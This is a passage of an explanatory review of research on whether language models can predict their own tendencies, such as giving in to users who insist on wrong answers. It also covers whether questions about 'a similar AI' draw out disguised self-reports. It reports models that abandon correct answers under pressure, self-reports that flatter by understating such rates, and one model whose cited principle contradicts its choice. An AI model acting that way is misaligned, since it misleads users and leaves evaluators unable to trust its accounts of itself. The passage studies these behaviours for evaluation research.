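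Lindsey prefers to call such cases "self-modeling" and keep "introspection" for access to internal states, for which he has separate evidence. In his *concept injection* experiments, he added the pattern of activations for a concept such as "dust" to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

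*Can LLMs Introspect?* disputes what this shows. Its researchers added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model toward a concept, and four open models often misclassified these as injections. The models may detect something unusual without identifying it as a change someone made to their activations. The researchers couldn't run the same test on Lindsey's Claude models. In any case, detecting a foreign pattern in one's current activations is a different ability from predicting how often one gives in to users.

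*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but not universal or reliable. Some of the evidence it cites for privileged access may show only likeness. Researchers sometimes train one model to explain another model's activations in words, and this usually works better when the explaining model starts as a copy of the one it explains.

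### If likeness is the explanation

Likeness could explain the self-prediction advantage in two ways, and they have different consequences for questions about "a similar AI".

A model might use its own answer as its prediction for every model. Its advantage in predicting itself would then partly carry over to other models, depending on how similar they are to it. For a near-copy, its answer would be both a self-report and a well-founded belief about the similar AI, so there would be no sharp line between a disguised self-report and an estimate based on its own case. The two would differ only in how much the model adjusted its own answer for differences between itself and the other AI.

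Alternatively, the answer might come only from knowledge that most models share, as the grammar results suggest, and not from the model's own case. Suppose a developer finetunes the model to give in to users far more often than its relatives do. The model's answer should rise with the behavior if it comes from the model's own behavior, but stay the same if it comes from shared knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar report that models predicted their own rates of behavior no better from their own measured record than from another model's record, which fits shared knowledge better.

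The phrase "a similar AI" also doesn't refer to any particular system. The related models in the grammar experiments were in fact similar, and Song and colleagues could measure how similar. An evaluator who asks about "a similar AI" has to decide which models to check the answer against. If she picks near-copies of the model being tested, an answer that is right about them will nearly always be right about that model too, whatever the answer was based on.

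## Does the advantage extend to sycophancy, dishonesty and other general tendencies?

The evidence for a self-prediction advantage comes almost entirely from narrow questions, in which a model forecasts a single response. For example, an evaluator might show the model a chemistry question, its own correct answer and one user's objection, and ask whether it would change that answer. A broad question, such as "How often would you give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer?", requires the model to estimate a rate across thousands of conversations, in many situations that the question doesn't list. Third-person questions are usually broad in this way.

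Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might answer the narrow question correctly but fail the broad one. When it reads the chemistry exchange, the model computes the activations from which it will produce its reply. These already contain information about the reply, so training only has to teach the model to report it. They don't contain the model's rate across conversations, which emerges as the same parameters produce many replies. A model could still state its rate if it had learned the figure as a fact. Blandfort and Pawar call this explanation an interpretation and haven't tested it by examining a model's internals.

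Some questions fall in between, such as how often a model would use a certain keyword in a hundred runs of the same prompt. One pass produces probabilities for the next word, so the rate is available in that pass if the answer is a single word. For a long answer, the model would have to anticipate many words it hasn't computed yet.

### Evidence for an advantage on single prompts

Some of the best evidence for self-knowledge concerns sycophancy. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to predict whether its answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. In one task, the cue was "Hint: A", added to an exam question. In another, it was an instruction that presented a story about a moral conflict as either the user's own or someone else's, since a sycophantic model judges users more kindly than strangers. In a third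 task, on refusals, the cue was the user's stated role, such as fiction writer.

The researchers took the correct explanations from the model before training. Training then shifted its behavior slightly, so some of those explanations became outdated. For example, if a hint changed the original model's answer to a question but no longer changed the trained model's answer, a model that had only memorized the explanations would still output that the hint mattered. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behavior in 79% of the hint cases, 82% of the moral stories and 63% of the refusals.

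Likeness can't easily explain this result, because the model is compared with its own earlier version, and general knowledge about AI assistants would fit both versions about equally well. The effect did depend on a training penalty that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. Without the penalty, the model's explanations fitted its old behavior better than its new behavior.

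Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one hint question into another and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The explanation therefore seems to draw on much the same computation as the answer, which fits what Blandfort and Pawar propose for single prompts.

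Models may also have an advantage in describing their own internal workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) finetuned several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. One task was to describe *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to particular content. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the feature into the explaining model's input and asked what kind of text activates it. Another model then scored how well the description matched a reference, from 0 to 100.

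Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 at explaining its own features. On the same features, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0, and the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had trained as an assistant scored 77.1, so close relatives shared the advantage. Li and colleagues also report that models explain each other better the more alike they are. In addition, the explaining model is given the activation, so the task tests whether it can interpret an internal state, but an evaluator's question about sycophancy doesn't include one.

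Li and colleagues found the same pattern of advantage in two other tasks, where models predicted what would happen if someone replaced some of the target model's activations or removed a hint from its prompt. The hint task comes closest to sycophancy, but it too tests predictions about one prompt at a time.

*Explaining a decision to somebody else.* *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an outsider predict the next. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first would judge another patient who differs in at most two recorded details, such as age and blood pressure. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

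(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it, it has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 33%.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to 36.5%. The models' own explanations beat those from other families' models by 1.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5. Even the 4.3-point advantage is small, equal to about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy for a predictor that starts at 70%. Some of the advantage may come from private reasoning that a model wrote before it answered and that the other models never saw, although the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage.

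The explanations helped least where the questions were closest to values. The average score was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to the principle it had cited.

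A model's general description of itself may be even less useful. In *The Quine Test* (2026), reading another model's self-description didn't make models behave more like that model. Their agreement with it ended 0.01 to 0.03 below the baseline. Models that read their own descriptions also behaved slightly less like themselves than models that just took the test twice. This suggests that the benefit of explaining a single decision doesn't carry over to general self-descriptions, although the descriptions might have been accurate and the readers might have failed to act on them.

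Researchers can also test what a model knows about its answers without asking it to describe itself. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, let models either answer a difficult question or pass it to a teammate. A model that can tell when it's likely to be wrong should pass those questions to the teammate. Many models did so to some extent, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty. But across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between being right and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed the ability on all four sets. Flattering self-reports can't explain these weak results, because the test didn't use self-reports. A bias toward answering might partly explain them, and OpenAI's models in particular nearly always answered more often than was good for the team.

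### Tests in which outsiders did as well

The hints in these experiments are artificial, and a researcher knows in advance which part of the prompt to ask about. *Would this change your answer?* studies causes that nobody planted. An automated system runs a model 30 times on each of a set of ordinary user prompts. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for odd behavior in the responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30.

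The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The model under test saw the transcript and the claim and answered yes or no.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had no advantage in predicting themselves when tested on claims of this kind. The researchers trained each model once on claims about itself and once on claims about the other, using 23,944 claims each time, then tested it on about 1,500 new claims about Qwen or 1,400 about Llama. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and saw only the transcript and the claim, so most of what any of the models could predict was apparently visible in the text.

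Li and colleagues had found an advantage for this same pair of models on hints, and the researchers aren't sure why their own result differs. The effect may be fragile. It may also take more data to appear on varied behavior, because a model has to learn what the target usually does before it can learn to use any private information it has. That first step is easy when a hint always takes the same form.

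The same kind of training did help Qwen3-8B report its own sycophancy. Qwen judged posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The user included an opinion about the verdict, and Qwen then had to say whether its judgment would change without that opinion. Before training, it always answered yes. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had swayed it and in 9% of those where it hadn't. Binder and colleagues' training had produced no significant gain on a similar question. But Claude Opus 4.8, answering about Qwen from the transcript alone, said yes in 67% and 12% of those cases, so the transcript again explains much of Qwen's success.

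Before training, the far larger Qwen3.5-397B did the opposite and always answered that its judgment would not change, even in the 150 cases where the opinion had swayed it. Only the larger model's answer looked like self-flattery, but neither model's answer gave any information about the case at hand. Each model repeated one answer throughout, although its test set contained equal numbers of both cases.

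Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, collected a wider range of questions, some of them about rates for a single prompt. One example shows how a model can answer a question about itself from general knowledge. Asked how often its solution to a programming problem would call the built-in function max(), Claude Opus 4.7 estimated 92%, reasoning that max() was "the idiomatic and most common choice". Only one of its five sampled solutions called it. Five samples give only a rough rate, and the researchers picked this case to illustrate failure. Still, the model reasoned from what programmers usually write, which differed from what it usually wrote itself.

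Zeng and colleagues also trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to flip an answer, and had them predict one another's behavior. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behavior better than Llama did. But the researchers found an advantage in self-prediction when they paired Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that a model's success depends at least as much on its general ability as on whether it is predicting itself. These comparisons, like those between Qwen and Llama on natural behavior, used small models, so they can't rule out an advantage in larger ones.

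### Training a model on its own tendencies

None of these tests requires a model to estimate how often it does something across many different situations. Blandfort and Pawar tried to train that ability directly, using the tendency to answer yes whatever the question. Suppose a model endorses risk-taking on 80% of the questions where "yes" endorses it and on 55% of those where "no" does. The difference of 25 percentage points is its *acquiescence gap*. Blandfort and Pawar chose this gap because it can differ widely between models that agree with the same statements, so a model can't predict its own gap well from knowledge of AI assistants in general.

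They measured four models on a collection of test questions from Anthropic and finetuned each model on its own results. A training example showed several questions of one kind and asked in how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer yes. The correct answer was the model's measured rate. They then tested the models on 40 categories of questions that they had left out of the training. The correlations below compare predicted with measured gaps:

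| Model | Before training | After training, with its old behavior | After training, with its new behavior | Change in the gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.042 |

The gains are large, and three of the models already did fairly well before training. These results are the strongest sign so far that a model can predict a tendency of its own that others don't share. But the prompts contained sample questions, so a model could have worked out how it would answer those and generalized from them. An evaluator who only asks about "a similar AI" gives the model no such examples. The correlations also don't show whether an outsider who had learned from the same records would predict the model's tendencies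 as well.

The last column shows a second difficulty. Training changed the tendency that the model was learning to predict, but the training records described its earlier behavior. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's descriptions of itself matched its earlier behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behavior changed most, also partly describes its earlier behavior. But in their published correlations, Llama's descriptions fit its new behavior better, much as Guo and colleagues found for single prompts.

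Learning about one tendency did little to improve the models' self-reports on others. Averaged across the other tests, no model's self-reports improved by more than 0.04 after the training. On sycophancy, which we might expect to be similar to a habit of saying yes, the correlation between self-report and behavior fell from 0 to −0.24 for Llama and from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma, but rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek. A negative correlation means that a model tends to predict it will give in least on the subjects where it gives in most.

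The clearest transfer was to DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias in decisions, where Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behavior, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Blandfort and Pawar subtract this 0.12 and attribute the remaining 0.29 to self-knowledge. By the same calculation, the other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14.

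They also trained models to predict properties of their single responses, as Binder and colleagues had done, and tested whether the skill extended to predicting rates. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on single responses rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates rose only from 0.13 to 0.20. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single responses also rose steeply, while its correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19. *Item-informed questions*, which show a model the exact test items whose outcome it has to predict, helped more than the training did. They raised the untrained Llama's correlation from 0.18 to 0.45. Training raised Llama's correlation on these questions only to 0.50, and Gemma and DeepSeek got slightly worse.

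We would expect this separation if a model computes single responses but has to memorize rates. We would also expect it if models could estimate rates from imagined examples but don't do so when asked. To distinguish these explanations, Blandfort and Pawar suggest having the model write its answer to each item first and then base its prediction on those answers. If that worked, the information was available all along. A researcher could also train a probe to read a model's rate from its activations. Blandfort and Pawar haven't run either test.

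However, Ackerman notes that Betley and colleagues (2025) got positive results when they used finetuning and self-reports to study what models know about their own preferences and tendencies. A model may find it easier to describe a tendency that researchers have just trained into it than one that developed unnoticed among thousands of others, and evaluators worry mostly about the unnoticed ones.

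### What a third-person question can reveal

Blandfort and Pawar's main study used nine tests, including one of lying under pressure. Untrained models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their behavior. Asking about a similar AI instead might remove a flattering bias from the answers, but it can't supply information the model doesn't have.

The model may instead have a *self-image*, which is whatever it says or represents about itself, whether or not this matches its behavior. Suppose a model gives in to users 60% of the time, but its self-image is of an assistant that gives in 30% of the time. It answers 0% when asked about itself and 30% when asked about "a similar AI". The second answer is franker and is a disguised self-report, but an evaluator who takes it as a measure of the model's behavior will still underestimate the rate by half. If a model lacks access to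 its tendencies, a third-person question can obtain at most a disguised report of its self-image.

The model's self-image may not even be specific to that model. If it came from the same training texts as the model's beliefs about chatbots, the model's self-image and its belief about AI assistants in general could both be 30%, and no wording of the question would distinguish them.

An evaluator is more likely to learn about the model itself if she describes a specific exchange and asks how a similar AI would respond, because the model might then work out its own likely reply and base its answer on that. But if she can write out the exchange, she can usually also give it to the model and see what it does. She most needs self-reports for situations that are too long or expensive to stage, which are also where a model would find it hardest to predict its own response.

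## How could one tell a disguised self-report from a belief about AI?

To tell a disguised self-report from a belief about AI in general, a researcher has to ask the model about several conditions and compare its answers with what it and other models do in each one.

### Splitting behavior into two parts

Blandfort and Pawar separate behavior that models share from behavior that is specific to one model. The simplest way to do this is by subtraction. If other models give in on 30% of law questions on average and Model A gives in on 50%, A's shared behavior on law is 30% and its model-specific behavior is +20 points. In every condition,

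A's rate = shared behavior + model-specific behavior.

An accurate self-report in disguise would follow A's rate, including both the shared and the model-specific part. A belief about AI in general would follow only the shared part. If A generalized from itself and then adjusted for differences, its answers would follow the shared part fully and the model-specific part to some extent. A disguised self-image would follow A's answers about itself, which may match neither part. Any of these answers could also be too low or too high overall.

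The figures below are invented. They show how often Model A gives in on four exam subjects and what it might answer about "a similar AI" in each case.

| Rates in % (invented) | History | Law | Chemistry | Physics | Correlation with A's behavior | Correlation with other models' average | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's behavior | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 | – | 0.45 | – |
| Other models' average | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0.45 | – | – |
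| Answers: accurate self-report, flattering | 5 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −20 |
| Answers: belief about AI in general | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Answers: A as the example, then adjusted | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Answers: self-image | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −25 |

Badly biased answers can contain more information about a model than unbiased ones. The answers 5, 25, 15 and 35 understate A's rates by 20 points on average, but they put all four subjects in the right order, and doubling them gives A's exact rates. The answers 30, 30, 50 and 50 are right on average, but they give the same figure for history and law, although A gives in five times as often on law. An evaluator who looked only at the signed bias would prefer the second set.

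The flattering answers are half of A's real rates because subtracting a fixed 20 points would make its 10% rate on history negative. Neither halving the rates nor subtracting a constant from them changes a correlation.

To illustrate the self-image, suppose A answers 10, 0, 0 and 10 when asked about itself, and 10 points higher in every subject when asked about a similar AI. Its answers about a similar AI then follow its description of itself, which is unrelated to how A behaves.

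These explanations are easy to distinguish here because A is an unusual model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how unusual a model is from two correlations. One is the correlation *r* between its measured rates and the average of the other models. The other is the *noise ceiling* *c*, the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach, given the random error in the measured rates. The model-specific share of the variation is then

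1 − (*r*/*c*)².

For Model A, whose rates contain no error, the model-specific share is 1 − 0.45², or about 0.8. Real rates do contain error. With 20 questions per subject, a model whose true rate is 30% will often score 20% or 40% by chance. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.75, the model-specific share is 0.36. Without the correction for error, it would appear to be 0.64, much of it noise.

Blandfort and Pawar's estimates range from about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions to about 0.97 for tests in which the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and a customer demands something the rules forbid, with sycophancy in between. On exam accuracy, an honest self-report and a sound belief about AI in general would be nearly the same, so failing to find self-knowledge there is very weak evidence that a model lacks it.

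I would treat the shares as a ranking, as Blandfort and Pawar do, because each share depends on which other models are in the comparison and the airline tests scored only seven conditions per model. The share is also an upper limit on what a model could report, since the model may be unable to know about some of its stable habits.

### Asking about a different subject

The simplest test keeps the question the same but changes "you" to "a similar AI" or "AI assistants in general", which directly measures how the subject affects the average answer. If A's answers average 20% about itself and 40% about AI in general, asking about "you" lowers the average by 20 points.

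The test is less informative about where the answers come from. If the answers about "you" predict A's behavior clearly better than the answers about AI in general, the word "you" has brought in some useful information. But if both predict A's behavior equally well, there are at least three possible reasons:

- Both sets of answers come from what A has learned about AI in general.
- Both are self-reports, and the question about AI in general obtains one in disguise.
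- The two sets come from different information that happens to be equally useful.

As an example of the last of these, suppose A answers 45, 35, 20 and 60 about itself and 30, 30, 50 and 50 about AI in general. Both sets of answers are right on average, and their correlations with A's behavior are 0.46 and 0.45. The answers about AI in general match other models' behavior perfectly, while A's answers about itself have a correlation of zero with it. A's self-report is therefore about as accurate as a purely general belief, even though all of its accuracy comes from behavior specific to A.

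Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced them. Part of their evidence was that outsiders gave much the same answers as participants. In one experiment, students read a sad passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change how moved they were. But 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the passage's impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common ideas about what moves a reader.

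*Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, objects that similarity between subjects' and observers' answers is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own mental processes. For example, a man who hits his thumb with a hammer and someone who sees it happen both know why his thumb hurts, so their agreement doesn't show that he had to guess.

The crib experiment is more convincing than the hammer case because the two groups agreed on something false. A correct self-report and a correct guess will match because both are correct. It's harder to explain why someone with access to her own reactions would make the same mistake as someone without it.

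A researcher can compare the errors in a model's answers about itself and about "a similar AI", as well as the accuracy of those answers. If both sets overstate model A's rate on history and understate it on law, they probably have a common source. That source could still be A's self-image, so shared errors alone don't indicate a belief about AI in general.

### Comparing the answers with other models' behavior

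The researcher can compare A's answers with A's behavior and with every other model's behavior to find out whose behavior the answers describe. In the invented example, the disguised self-report has a correlation of 1.00 with A and 0.45 with the others, while the belief about AI in general has a correlation of 0.45 with A and 1.00 with the others. This comparison doesn't use the signed bias, so it can still identify a flattering self-report as a self-report.

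She should score the answers against each of the other models separately as well as against their average. Averaging smooths out individual models' peculiarities and random error, so general knowledge tends to fit the average better than it fits any one model. A's answers could therefore match the average better than they match A's behavior, even if they contained some information about A.

A's answers may also fit A's behavior well just because that behavior is easy to predict. Suppose A's answers correlate at 0.5 with A's behavior and 0.3 with Model B's. This looks like an own-model advantage of 0.2. But if B's answers also correlate at 0.5 with A's behavior and 0.3 with B's, then A's behavior is easier to predict for both models. If B's answers instead correlate at 0.3 with A's behavior and 0.5 with B's, each model's answers fit its own behavior best. Blandfort and Pawar score every model's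 answers against every model's behavior, which makes this check possible.

If model A's answers about "a similar AI" describe A better than they describe other models, they contain information about A. This doesn't establish that A has privileged access to itself, since similarity between the model answering and the model described can produce the same advantage. But an evaluator may not need to know whether the information came from privileged access.

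The comparison with behavior misses a disguised self-report if A's self-image doesn't match how it behaves. In the table, the answers 20, 10, 10 and 20 have no correlation with any model's behavior. To detect this case, the researcher has to compare A's third-person answers with its self-reports and with those of other models. If the answers fit A's self-reports much better than the others', they are probably disguised self-reports. If they fit all the self-reports equally well, the models may share a belief about how an AI behaves, or they may just react in the same way to words like "chemistry".

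A researcher can also name another model in the question. If she asks Model A how often Model B gives in, she can compare the answer with how often B actually does. If A's answers still follow the behavior specific to A, that would be good evidence that A bases its answers about other models on its own behavior.

### The gap between the two answers

Another test is to subtract a model's answers about AI in general from its answers about itself. Suppose A answers 5, 25, 15 and 35 about itself and 30, 30, 50 and 50 about AI in general. The gaps are −25, −5, −35 and −15. On average A places itself 20 points lower, but the gap is smallest on law and physics, the subjects on which it gives in more than other models do. The gaps correlate at 0.89 with A's model-specific behavior. If A had only subtracted 20 points from a general estimate to flatter itself, all four gaps would be −20.

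A model can pass this test by flattering itself, without any self-knowledge. Suppose the usual rates of giving in are 30, 30, 50 and 50, and an invented Model B gives in at one fifth of those rates, or 6, 6, 10 and 10. Its model-specific behavior is the difference, −24, −24, −40 and −40. B has no information about its own behavior. It answers 30, 30, 50 and 50 about AI in general, and halves those figures to 15, 15, 25 and 25 for itself because lower figures sound better. The gaps between its two sets of answers are −15, −15, −25 and −25, which correlate perfectly with its model-specific behavior.

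This happens because simple subtraction leaves some shared behavior in the remainder. B's rates are lower than other models' everywhere, but they rise and fall exactly as theirs do. A *partial correlation* solves this problem. The researcher finds the straight line that best predicts B's behavior from the other models' average and keeps only what the line fails to predict. She does the same with B's answers and then correlates the two remainders. The line predicts B's behavior completely, so nothing remains to correlate. For Model A, the remainders of its behavior are −20, +20, −20 and +20, and those of its flattering self-report correlate perfectly with them.

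Blandfort and Pawar use partial correlations to test whether a model's answers add anything to the other models' average. They regard a positive result as necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge, because any information that the average lacks can produce one. For example, suppose A is a small model compared with much larger ones. A may have picked up a belief about chatbots from articles about earlier, weaker systems, and that belief could fit what the average leaves unexplained about A well without being about A. In that case, other models should be able to predict the same unexplained part from the same general belief, so the researcher should check their answers too.

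The test can also miss a disguised self-report. A might answer 5, 25, 15 and 35 about itself and 25, 45, 35 and 55 about a similar AI. Both sets contain A's model-specific behavior, but it cancels out when she subtracts one from the other, leaving a gap of 20 points in every subject. A model that knew nothing about itself could produce the same gap by answering 10, 10, 30 and 30 about itself and 30, 30, 50 and 50 about a similar AI. So she also needs to calculate the partial correlation for the third-person answers on their own.

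### When people use themselves as the example

Even if A's third-person answers follow its own behavior, they may still express sincere beliefs about other AIs, because someone who knows little about others can reasonably start from their own case.

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, found that people's estimates of what others would choose tend to vary with their own choice. They asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and 60% agreed. The students then estimated how many others would agree. The average estimate was 62.2% among those who had agreed and 33.0% among those who had refused.

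The *false consensus effect* is the difference between those two estimates. People can show it without believing they are in the majority. A tightrope walker may know that few people would walk a tightrope, but he still shows the effect if he thinks it is a little more common than other people think it is.

The students who agreed were almost exactly right about the others. A researcher who had asked only them might have concluded that they were well informed and that their own choice played no part. The influence of that choice shows only when they are compared with students who chose differently. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether models use themselves as the example needs to compare models that behave differently.

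It would be equally wrong to read the 62.2% as a self-report. One group of students all agreed and the other all refused, a difference of 100 percentage points, but their average estimates differed by only 29 points. The students' own choices influenced their estimates but didn't fully determine them, as in the table's example of a model that starts from itself and adjusts.

Ross and colleagues treated this influence as a bias. According to Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that it can be rational. Let *p* be the share of people who would agree, and suppose a student has no idea what *p* is, so that she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a *uniform prior*, and her expected value of *p* is 1/2. She then notices that she herself would agree. If she is a typical member of the population, this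 "yes" is nine times as likely when *p* is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. She should therefore weight each possible value of *p* by *p* itself, which gives a new expected value of

∫*p*² d*p* ÷ ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A student who would refuse should arrive at 1/3 by the same reasoning.

These values are close to the students' averages of 62.2% and 33.0%, but the match is partly luck, because the results for the two signs differed greatly. For "Repent", the estimates were 63.5% and 23.3%, which are further apart than a uniform prior allows. For "Eat at Joe's", they were 60.8% and 43.3%, which are closer together.

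Dawes (1999) explains that the inference works in general because correlation is symmetric. If a common behavior is more likely to turn up in any one person, then a behavior that turns up in one person, including oneself, is more likely to be common. *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence* (Dawes and Mulford, 1996) also reports that people who believed more strongly that majorities were like them predicted other people's responses more accurately. One would expect this, because if 70% of people would agree to something, then 70% of people will guess the majority correctly by assuming that it is like them.

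The argument is weaker when people know how others answered. If *k* of *n* people answer "yes", the uniform prior gives an expected share of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so each additional answer matters less than the one before. Krueger and Clement had students imagine the sandwich-board experiment and told them that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed. By their calculation, one answer among 20 should shift the estimate by about 4.5 points, but students who would have agreed gave estimates about 15 points higher than students who would have refused. In another of their experiments, students' own answer to a personality question influenced their estimates more than twice as much as a randomly chosen stranger's answer, though statistically the two should have counted about equally.

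Generalizing from oneself can therefore be good or bad reasoning, depending on what else one knows. A language model has read a great deal about other AIs, so it is more like the students who knew about 20 other people than those who knew only about themselves. If it weighed that evidence well, its own case would have little influence. Experiments on students can't show whether models do weigh it well.

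These experiments also don't prove that the students' own choice caused their estimates. A student who imagined that wearing the sandwich board would be very embarrassing would have refused for that reason and expected others to do the same. Similarly, a model that finds chemistry questions confusing might give in on them and predict that other AIs would too, without using its own behavior as evidence.

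### Changing the model's behavior

Researchers can get around this problem by deliberately changing a model's behavior and seeing whether its answers change too. Suppose further training changes Model A's rates from 10, 50, 30 and 70 to 70, 30, 50 and 10, while other models behave as before. An accurate disguised self-report would follow the new rates, while a belief about AI in general would stay at 30, 30, 50 and 50, and its correlation with A's behavior would fall from 0.45 to −0.45.

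Binder and colleagues' second finetuning of GPT-4o was an experiment of this kind, though they asked only about "you". To learn about third-person answers, the researcher should ask about both subjects before and after the change:

| Answers about "you" | Answers about "a similar AI" | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the new behavior | Follow the new behavior | The third-person answer contains a self-report, or the training has changed A's beliefs about AI in general |
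| Follow the new behavior | Stay the same | A has some information about its own change but answers about other AIs from general belief |
| Stay the same | Follow the new behavior | Flattery or a fixed denial hides the change in A's self-report, or the training has changed A's beliefs about AI in general |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | A has no usable information about its change, and both answers could come from general belief or an outdated self-image |

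The third row would be the best case for the indirect method, because a model that always answers 0% about itself would show its change only in its answers about another AI.

Training can change a model's beliefs about AI in general because the training examples are evidence about AI. A thousand conversations in which an assistant gives in to users might teach Model A that assistants tend to give in. Binder and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o outside its training examples, argue that another model trained on the same examples would be unlikely to shift in the same way. A researcher could therefore train Model B on the same conversations as a control. If each model's third-person answers follow the shifts in its own behavior, the conversations alone can't explain both results. If both models' answers change in the same way although their behavior changed differently, the training probably altered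 what both believe about AI.

The size of the change also matters. Suppose A's rate on history rises by 60 points and its answer about a similar AI rises by 15. A might be treating itself as one example among several, or it might be giving a self-report that understates the change by three quarters because of flattery. If its answer about itself also rises by 15 points, the third-person answer is probably repeating the self-report. If its answer about itself rises by 60, A has the information but gives its own case limited weight when it answers about others.

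None of this detects a self-image that never matched A's behavior, because such a self-image wouldn't be expected to change when the behavior does. To test for one, the researcher could change the self-image by training A on false statements saying that it often gives in on history questions. If A then answered that a similar AI gives in more often on those questions, but its own behavior had not changed, its answers would be following its self-image. She would have to measure A's behavior again, since training a model to describe itself differently may also change what it does.

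## What changes when the question is about AI in general instead of "you"?

The main study in *Strangers to Themselves*, a September 2026 preprint by Blandfort and Pawar, compares the two questions most directly. They asked language models how often "you" would do something and how often "capable AI agents in general" would do it, then compared both answers with what each model did. The answers about AI in general predicted a model's own behavior at least as well as its answers about itself did.

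The study covers nine behavioral tests and twelve model settings from six labs. Six are small or mid-sized models, such as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other six come from three larger models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with reasoning off and with a low level of reasoning.

### From a school subject to a score

For the sycophancy test, Blandfort and Pawar took 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The model answers a question, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. The model's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its initially correct answers that it gives up.

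Next, the researchers collect predictions. For a self-report, the model reads a short description of the situation, including the subject, and predicts in how many of 100 such cases it would switch to the user's answer. For the generic-subject question, it reads the same description and estimates how many of 100 capable AI agents would switch. In the item-informed versions, the model sees each of the 20 questions with the user's objection and predicts each outcome separately. The average of these 20 predictions is its prediction for the subject.

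The researchers used 34 of the subjects to choose between versions of each prompt, such as one with and one without a plea for an honest answer. They held back the other 23 for the final scoring. A model's score is the correlation between its predicted and measured rates across those 23 subjects.

Llama-3.3-70B scored zero on its self-report because it answered 0% every time. It scored 0.20 when it saw the exact questions. A prediction based on the average rate at which the other models gave in on each subject scored 0.37, even though it doesn't involve asking Llama anything.

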